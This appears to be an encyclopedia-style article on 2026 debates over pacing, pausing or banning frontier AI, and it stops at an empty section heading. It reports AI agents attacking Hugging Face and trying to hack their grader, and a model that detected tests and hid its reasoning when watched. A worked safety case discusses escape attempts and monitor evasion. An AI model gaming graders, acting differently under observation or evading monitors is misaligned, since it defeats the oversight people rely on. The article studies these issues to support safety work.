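# Developing advanced AI with safety precautions or holding it back

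## What precaution, pacing and restraint mean

Researchers, company heads and politicians who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe disagree about how to respond. Some would keep building it with safety precautions, and would slow down if the precautions require it. Others would hold it back by pausing the most advanced work or permanently banning some kinds of system. Critics of both groups expect precaution to do more harm than good.

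By late 2026 the disagreement had reached the US Congress and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer that makes the Claude models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for slower progress and for laws to secure it, but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar responded the same evening that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to do this in September, though it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace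 the frontier*, returned to his earlier analogy of a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He argued that the driver has to stop because slowing to 50 would not help, and he judged Amodei's proposal equivalent to slowing to 85.

### Terms and feared harms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them. The boundary moves as models improve, so a law needs a measurable threshold. Sanders and Casar chose to measure computing power. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the House bill's threshold as 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training, which the responsible official would adjust every year. Computing power is a rough measure of ability, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

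*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because training rewards whatever a developer can score, and a system may learn to raise its score in ways nobody wanted. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) stresses that nobody had asked the agents to attack their targets, and that they also tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance.

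*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable successors. It can be partial, with humans still involved, or *full*, with no human taking part. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Amodei thinks full self-improvement is beyond current models but possible in the near future.

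*Superintelligence* usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines it more broadly. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, that someone could easily modify to do so, or that could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. The definition in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* instead uses "exceeds" and "most domains". A ban using the summary's looser wording would cover AI at roughly human level. President Trump told the United Nations in September that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the term may mean any kind of AI in official US texts from that autumn.

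People fear that such systems will be misused. A model that knows enough biology could help someone turn a pathogen into a weapon, and one that can find software flaws could help someone break into bank and hospital networks. People also fear loss of control, which could happen without anyone intending harm. A capable system could pursue an aim its makers did not intend and evade correction or shutdown, leaving people unable to regain authority over it. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These are the judgements of well-informed people, but nobody has a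 way to measure such a probability.

### From no special measures to prohibition

Seven policies cover most of what anyone has proposed. The table orders them roughly by strictness.

| Policy | What stops | What would restart it |
|---|---|---|
| No special measures | Nothing; ordinary civil and criminal law still applies | Nothing to restart |
| Safeguards at release | The release of a model that fails its tests, while work inside the company goes on | A passed test, usually after the developer adds protections |
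| Safeguards from training onward | A training run, or use inside the company, that carries too much risk | A satisfactory risk assessment |
| Pacing | The next gain in capability, for a while | The end of a waiting period, or evidence that safety work has caught up |
| Temporary pause | All training above a stated level | A date |
| Moratorium until conditions are met | All training above a stated level | The conditions, however long they take |
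| Permanent prohibition | Building or deploying a stated class of system | Only a change in the law |

The Trump administration's position was largely permissive. Speaking about superintelligence, the president told the United Nations, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Yet in June 2026 he had signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models come out.

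Checks at release suit dangers from how customers use a model, but they come too late for dangers that arise inside the company. Before release, staff already use the model, a thief could copy it, and agents being tested may escape onto other people's networks. Amodei therefore wants companies to assess risk each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally. He would let regulators block training and internal use as well as releases, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

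Pacing is harder to define because model training continues. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. Amodei defines it as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. Neither definition specifies a speed. Dean W. Ball, who signed a letter in favour of pacing, wrote that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's (quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*). For example, if AI researchers would otherwise make progress five times as fast as now, limiting them to three times would be pacing in Ball's sense, even though people would still see progress speed up.

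The specific waits proposed or adopted so far are modest. Amodei proposes that federal law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait. It also delayed pre-training its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

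A temporary pause and a moratorium may stop the same work and differ only in how they end. The Sanders–Casar bill contains a moratorium, although its sponsors call it a pause. While it lasted, nobody in the United States could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the computing threshold, or deploy one that was still unreleased. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had set the required safety rules. A determined government could meet these administrative conditions without any advance in alignment. By contrast, a moratorium that lasted until scientists agreed that superintelligence is controllable might never end.

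The bill's other half is an outright prohibition that would bar any person or company from developing or deploying superintelligence. The new department would supervise the destruction of any that existed, and individual violators could face up to 20 years in prison. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments generally to adopt such a prohibition without waiting for another warning shot.

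However, a measure's strictness depends on what it covers as well as how long it lasts. A permanent ban on superintelligence alone would leave every present-day product on sale, whereas a six-month stop to all large training runs would interrupt the whole industry, so the temporary measure could be the harsher one while it lasted. Some proposals don't fit any row of the table. Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. A limit that stayed fixed would prohibit everything above it, while one that regulators raised every year would be a form of pacing.

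### A halt that depends on a threshold

Suppose a law lets companies develop models until one can do AI research from start to finish without human help. Its developer must then halt until it can show that the model stays under its operators' control and that outsiders cannot steal it. Whether this law works as a precaution or a moratorium depends on how hard that evidence is to produce, which the law does not determine, and just as much on where the threshold is set. If a company can produce the evidence in a month, the halt amounts to a safety inspection. But if nobody knows how to produce it, every company that reaches the threshold must stop indefinitely, and the law gradually becomes a moratorium on the whole industry. A threshold below the ability of current models would impose an immediate pause, while a very high one might never stop anyone.

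NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes Amodei's plan for checkpoints, where a model that reaches a defined capability threshold needs evidence of specific safety properties before it can advance or go on sale. In November he proposed that regulators block the training or deployment of models above such thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He gave no values for the thresholds, which he would leave to a qualified agency, so we can't yet tell how often his plan would stop anyone.

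Restraint can move towards precaution just as easily. If the new department in the Sanders–Casar bill opened quickly and wrote mild rules, ordinary licensing would replace the moratorium, though the ban on superintelligence would remain in force.

These approaches all depend on tests of what a model can do and would do. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that scientists and regulators do not know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, and that case-by-case approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, a threshold law can also keep a halt in place too long, because a regulator who distrusts the tests has no grounds for ending it.

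The two camps still differ in their default. Precautions, including pacing, allow a developer to proceed unless someone finds a reason to stop it, whereas restraint bars it from building the systems in question unless someone finds a reason to allow it. A prohibition allows no exceptions. A threshold law applies the first default below a set level of capability and the second above it, which is why people on both sides can support one while expecting quite different results.

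### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* comes from environmental law, where it refers to a family of rules about acting on a serious threat before the science is settled. The term translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which German lawmakers applied in the 1970s to air pollution whose effects they could not yet prove.

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from the United Nations' 1992 Earth Summit. It says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. The strong version comes from a January 1998 conference of 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. They held that when an activity threatens harm to health or the environment,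 precautionary measures should be taken even if some causes and effects are not fully established, and that the proponent of the activity, not the public, "should bear the burden of proof". Unlike Rio's, the Wingspread wording does not require the damage to be serious or irreversible, and it does not mention cost.

Applied to AI, the Rio rule excludes the argument that governments should wait until the danger is certain, but it leaves open which policy they should adopt. Suppose two legislators both regard loss of control as a serious and irreversible threat. One votes for compulsory testing because she thinks a ban would forfeit medical advances and rival states would ignore it. The other votes for the ban because he thinks the tests would miss the danger. Both votes are consistent with the rule. The legislators disagree about which measure is cost-effective, and the rule does not settle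 that. Weak versions of the precautionary principle also tend to require whoever proposes a measure to justify it, which favours the cheaper safeguards when evidence is thin.

Wingspread shifts that burden to the developer. A drug company can meet it with clinical trials, but an AI company that plans to build something more capable than its examiners has no accepted way to do so. If regulators took the burden literally, the company would have to wait. The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations adopted in 1982, had already applied such a rule to the environment, stating that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand the potential adverse effects. Wingspread is slightly weaker, because "precautionary measures" could mean strict safeguards rather than a halt, and the statement does not specify how much proof is enough. It favours restraint without requiring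 it, and critics call rules of this strength vague and self-cancelling.

Other versions fall between these two. The legal scholar R. B. Stewart distinguished four in 2002, and they correspond fairly well to the AI policies above. In the mildest, uncertainty does not automatically rule out regulation. Another calls for a margin of safety, which a capability threshold provides if regulators set it below the point of danger. A stricter one requires the best available protective technology unless the proponent of an activity shows that it poses no appreciable risk, and the strictest prohibits the activity until the proponent has shown this. Amodei's checkpoints also place the burden of proof on the proponent, but only for models above the threshold.

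### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known attempt to secure a pause also put the burden of proof on developers. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories held that nobody should develop powerful systems without first being confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

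The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to develop shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes. They wanted work on existing systems to shift toward making them safer and easier to interpret, and did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. The precedents they named were human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics. Signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Olle Häggström, who later criticized Amodei's pacing. The institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023.

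No pause followed. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* described the work as "still charging ahead". Axios credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI, and pointed to the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had since obtained from technology companies and to a British summit on frontier AI planned for November. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, since the models themselves were also alarming people. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter's authors had been "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, had by then shifted his hopes to the British summit. In September 2026, Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because studying models that could not yet act coherently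 in the world would have taught researchers little about aligning models that could.

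## The case for continuing with precautions

People who would keep building advanced AI under precautions think that careful developers can lower its risks, and that leaving the work to others would raise them. Amodei gives the fullest version of the case in his essays of September and November 2026. His argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI.
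2. Advanced AI would bring very large benefits.
3. If careful developers stop, others will build it anyway.
4. Safety researchers need capable models to study.
5. Careful developers should therefore build AI with safeguards, and slow down where the safeguards lag.

### How far care can lower the risk

Amodei argues that precautions can change the chance that AI causes a disaster. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon, he says, depends on which safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they are willing or legally obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that well-built systems could help defend against careless or malicious ones. He concedes that nobody can reduce the risk to zero, but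 thinks the right choices can make it "very small".

Carelessness clearly makes AI more dangerous. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei blames some incidents at Anthropic partly on imperfect filtering of broken training environments, and a company can improve its filtering. The claim that care can make the risk very small is much stronger, and Amodei himself admits that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models. Infobae also mentions an Anthropic safety lead who put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent. Unless he and Amodei disagree about the risk, his estimate implies that the industry is not yet making the right choices.

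Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry, calls Amodei's first premise the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. He does not think that good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk of superintelligence to an acceptable level, and he complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he argues that the companies' actual plan is to improve their alignment and monitoring methods gradually and hope for the best. He believes that every scheme he knows of either hands control to the AI systems or would turn out worse or collapse, so he concludes that people should not build superintelligence at all. If he is right, a company could follow every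 procedure perfectly and still have no way to keep humans in charge.

The complaint about assertion is fair, since Amodei describes several ways in which care lowers risk but doesn't argue that together they make it very small. Mowshowitz's conclusion has a gap too, because the failure of every plan he has seen doesn't prove that nobody will find a better one. A good safety record with present models can't settle their disagreement, which is about systems that could outwit the people checking them.

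### What would happen if careful developers stopped

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and to greatly speed up economic growth. But these benefits count against stopping only if they depend on models more capable than today's. Rodriguez argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that existing models could transform science and medicine, and that people could keep using them if companies built nothing stronger. If so, a pause would delay some benefits and leave many others unaffected. Delay still matters to people who are already ill. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

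The premise about rivals is stronger for a company acting alone than for a joint halt. Anthropic has said that a pause by one laboratory would change which company leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Amodei, its chief executive, also fears that authoritarian states, above all China, would build the technology first. But Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judges that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, a halt by both companies would hold the frontier back until another developer caught up.

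Whether it is safer for a careful company to build superintelligence or to stop depends on what its rivals would do. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless company building it has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one has a 5 per cent chance. If a careless company would certainly go ahead when the careful one stopped, building carefully is safer. But if there is an 80 per cent chance that everyone else would stop too, stopping leaves a risk of only 4 per cent (a fifth of 20), so stopping is safer. Now suppose Mowshowitz is right about superintelligence and care lowers the risk only to 18 per cent. Stopping is then safer if the chance that everyone else would stop too exceeds 10 per cent.

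These calculations leave out the benefits. They also overstate how much a careful company reduces risk, because they assume that its presence keeps careless companies from building at all. Careless companies would build alongside it, so the careful company lowers the overall risk only if it changes how its rivals behave, which Amodei thinks Anthropic can do.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls this influence a "race to the top", in which a company shows by example that responsible practices are possible and competition then pushes others to adopt them. He insists that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Rivals can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down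 which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few such conversations those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He reports similar effects with customers and the press.

Most of the evidence for this is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz thinks the recruiting effect is real and usually good, but he worries that candidates may name a practice to look like a good cultural fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about what matters to recruits. As a public example, Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that after the September essay committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access), Altman promised that OpenAI would have them too.

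Letting evaluators in is a far smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down. Rodriguez notes that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. In 2025, she adds, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. So although competition spreads precautions that are easy to adopt, it can also lead companies to drop those that put them at a disadvantage. By November Amodei accepted that self-regulation was not enough, because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. According to Diario TI, he wants the rules to be compulsory, as in aviation and medicine.

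Amodei admits that the race to the top has another drawback. A company can do more to raise other companies' standards when it leads the field, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." In a footnote he adds that the method still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz's second objection builds on both points. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, which induces its competitors to run both races. He considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", and since the company could have some influence from second place, he thinks the extra influence it gains by leading doesn't justify speeding up the field.

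Nobody has measured how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling behind, or how much its lead speeds up its rivals. Amodei argues from the company's record, saying that it has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Even if Anthropic had always made such sacrifices, its effect on rivals would still be unknown, and whether the strategy makes the world safer depends on that effect.

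### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. These reasons mostly explain why a pause would be undesirable. On feasibility, he has said elsewhere that geopolitical adversaries would carry on, and that proposing even slight restrictions had put him up against trillions of dollars of capital.

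Amodei does not rule out a pause under all circumstances. His September essay sets out four possible agreements with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* In June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, in a statement quoted in IGP's *anthropic tries to revive the ai pause* (2026). So "infeasible" seems to mean that nobody can secure a pause at present. "Undesirable" is harder to reconcile with wanting the option, unless Amodei's objection is to a pause that rivals could ignore.

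Amodei claims that people can build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz could accept this conditional, and he thinks the condition already holds for superintelligence. Amodei doesn't say what evidence would change Anthropic's mind or who outside the company could decide that it should. If Anthropic found that safe AI was impossible and stopped alone, Amodei's own premise implies that its rivals would carry on and the danger would remain.

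### What changed his mind about pacing

Amodei has called for stronger measures over time. At first, Anthropic mainly sought laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In September he concluded that companies must also improve their models more slowly, and in November he set out principles for a law.

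Amodei gives two causes for the September change. One was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which he thinks every frontier company should treat as its own failure. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He warned that, if left unchecked, this acceleration could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

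The evidence for that acceleration is mixed. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, sets out both sides. METR guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic was due to AI, but it used the company's own measure of capability and data that outsiders cannot see. The writer Ramez Naam has argued that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but find that each further gain takes more resources. Amodei's case for pacing depends on there being a serious chance that capabilities will outpace safeguards, not on METR's guess being exactly right. The sceptics give reasons to think that chance is smaller than he believes.

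Amodei argues that researchers need capable models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught them little, but he calls current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight. Researchers could keep studying those models during a pause, so his argument no longer counts against one. For it to do so, he would have to show that the most important failures appear only in models stronger than today's. That may well be true of superintelligence, but then researchers could study those failures only after someone had created the danger.

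Slowing down where safeguards lag also requires someone to notice the lag. Rodriguez describes outside tests of OpenAI's Astra, a model so good at hacking that the company had paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security. Astra identified the tests as tests about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Amodei's conclusion can protect people only if developers treat an inconclusive test as a reason to wait.

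### What frontier-company employees requested

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement whose signatories later numbered more than 1,300. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society may need to buy time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and forms of governance that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

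The employees are asking for the means to slow AI development. Unlike the signatories of the 2023 open letter, they did not name a date, a capability threshold or a model that anyone should stop building. A government could grant their whole request without ever slowing AI development. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, defends this kind of preparation. Fist and Khan are unsure how near or how dangerous automated AI research is, and favour steps that would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated.

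People could sign the statement for different reasons. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Leo Gao, of OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Both comments fit Amodei's claim that a company cannot do much by stopping alone, but Gao's also fits the view that companies should stop together. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many employees would prefer pacing to a pause.

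### The argument from international law

The lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about how likely it is. They start from the Rio Declaration's weak version of the precautionary principle. The declaration concerned the environment, but later treaties apply the principle to chemicals and biotechnology, and Druzin and colleagues think it now extends to dangerous technologies in general. They also rely on a 2011 opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber tied precaution to a state's duty of due diligence, and held that this duty applies where evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

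The second part of their argument relies on the human right to life. International human rights law does not bind companies directly, but states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those that private companies create. The harm need not be imminent. In a case against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. By this reasoning, a government would fail in its duty if it let companies develop, without assessment or regulation, a technology capable of killing everyone.

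The duty to regulate AI is a reasonable extension of existing law, but not a settled part of it. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law, and some scholars still think it applies only to the environment. Lawyers also disagree about whether it requires states to act or only justifies them if they do. The Human Rights Committee explicitly endorsed a precautionary approach to the right to life, but did so when writing about environmental degradation and climate change.

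Even if courts accepted the extension, it would not oblige states to halt AI development. The proposal closest to a halt comes from Druzin and colleagues, who would move the burden of proof to developers and keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential harms, including existential ones. Taken literally, that could block the release of frontier models for years. But they acknowledge that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal from a precautionary approach in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. The Rio wording also covers only cost-effective measures, which leaves room to argue that a halt costs too much.

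The law might still require governments to consider a halt. Druzin and colleagues argue that if developers cannot design AI that respects the right to life, states must ask whether continuing the AI programmes is compatible with that right. The Council of Europe's convention on AI requires its parties to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses. Precaution can also help a state defend restrictions against trade law claims. On this account, a government may halt development and may have to consider doing so, but it can meet its obligations with regulation that lets development continue.

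### The commercial interest of those who hold this view

Anthropic earns money from the technology that Amodei says it must keep building. The company listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. It released two frontier models that month, and its share price rose 5 per cent the day his second essay came out.

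In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his business, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering. Karpf notes that Amodei's September proposals would all benefit Anthropic, for instance by making its rivals adopt testing and auditing it already does. Karpf also complains that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, but this fits the November essay less well, because by then Amodei was asking for binding law.

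Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the policy group LawAI, says that Anthropic had supported exactly one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, the bill was an industry draft that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. This criticism is stronger than one about Anthropic's motives because it concerns what the company did. It counts against Anthropic's reliability as an advocate for the laws Amodei describes, though those laws could still be good.

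A financial motive for arguing that care can make superintelligence safe enough, or that rivals will carry on, doesn't show whether either premise is true. Personal sacrifice doesn't settle the question either. Kim recounts in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, left Anthropic before his stock options vested and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Giving up the money is good evidence that Coxon means what he wrote, but he could still be wrong about the risk.

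The interest matters most where outsiders have to take a developer's word. Amodei's claims about Anthropic's influence on its rivals are hard to check from outside. His promise to stop is an even weaker safeguard, because the people deciding whether AI had become too dangerous to build would have the most to lose by saying so. To test the company's sincerity, Bullock proposes that someone write the strong federal bill Amodei describes in his essay and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

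## What precautions require in development and deployment

Precautions can begin before a company trains a model and continue until it withdraws the model from use. Suppose a company is planning a frontier model called Heron, which it expects to be much better than its current model at biology, programming and AI research, and Congress has turned the five principles in Amodei's November essay into law. The company would have to assess Heron's risks, submit it to outside tests, admit embedded evaluators, wait before using it to build a successor, and hold it back if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. According to Diario TI, Amodei would apply these duties only to frontier companies, not smaller ones.

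### Before training

The company starts with a risk assessment that predicts what Heron may be able to do and explains how the company will align the model, monitor it and prevent its theft. Under Amodei's plan, as summarized in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion column hostile to him, the company would share key sensitive material with evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing it. Some secrecy makes sense because a public list of security gaps would help a thief, but the public must then rely on the few people who read the full version. If regulators found the risk unacceptable, they could forbid the training run after a defined administrative process, a power that only the company's own managers have without such a law.

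Predictions made before training are unreliable because developers often learn what a model can do only after building it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. Companies allow for this with capability thresholds, which specify the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of ability. Heron's developer might decide that if the model can guide a biology student through growing a dangerous virus, nobody outside a small team may use it until filters block such requests. OpenAI uses such levels and classed GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for self-improvement, Diario TI reports.

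A developer has to act well before its model reaches the threshold. Suppose the biology threshold is solving 50 per cent of a set of laboratory problems, and the company tests its model, Heron, every two weeks during training. If the score could rise by 15 points between tests, the company must act at 35 per cent, because Heron might reach 50 per cent by the next test. If the filters also take six weeks to build, the score could rise by another 45 points in that time. No score is then low enough to justify waiting, so the company must have the filters ready before training begins.

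Security also has to come early, because even a half-trained model might be worth stealing. A model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, hold everything it has learned. Anyone who copied Heron's weights could run it without the company's filters or monitoring.

Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks to protect the weights better and improve alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was transferring more than 100 others. It also began requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive work, and reviewed the data and practice environments it uses to train its models.

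Amodei said the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, The Straits Times reports. Outsiders don't know how serious those issues were or how many remain, so they can't tell from the number how much safer the weights are. A better test is to have skilled people try to steal the weights. Amodei wants the law to require this kind of *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

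Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the improvements fell short by January. Anthropic will judge whether they do. He also described the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and conceded that the delay is small in a race where only a few months often separate the American laboratories. Anthropic did hold back a training run for safety, but nobody outside the company could have ordered the delay or can stop the company from ending it.

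### A safety case for internal use

Once Heron is trained, staff want it to write code and run experiments. Before they start, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have long had to write such documents. A very small one for Heron might look like this:

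| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next 90 days, Heron can do programming tasks for staff without getting a copy of itself onto an outside network |
| Argument | Heron rarely tries to copy itself out, and a monitoring system stops it when it does |
| Evidence about Heron | In 300 test tasks that offered an easy chance to escape, it made no attempt |
| Evidence about the monitor | Staff staged 100 escape attempts, and the monitor stopped 95 |

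The test results don't support the claim, though both look good. If Heron tried to escape in 1 per cent of tasks, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests, so its clean run can only rule out rates much above 1 per cent with reasonable confidence. At 10,000 tasks a day, a 1 per cent rate would mean 100 escape attempts a day, and a monitor that misses 5 in 100 would let five through.

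To expect at most one escape over the 90 days, the company would need about 135,000 clean tests instead of 300. It would probably do better to change how Heron is used, for example by giving it far fewer tasks or cutting off its internet access, and then write a new safety case for that use. A safety case is valuable mainly because someone who disagrees can point to the step that fails, which is hard to do with a general assurance that a model is safe.

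Even 135,000 tests would be weak evidence of safety if Heron could tell it was being tested and behaved better as a result. The calculations also assume that real escape attempts are no harder to catch than staged ones, but a model that knew how the monitor worked might evade it more often. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to get better at recognising tests and current methods of auditing alignment to become less effective, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. He wants frontier companies to agree on norms for red-teaming the safety cases of powerful new models before anyone uses those models.

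### Embedded evaluators

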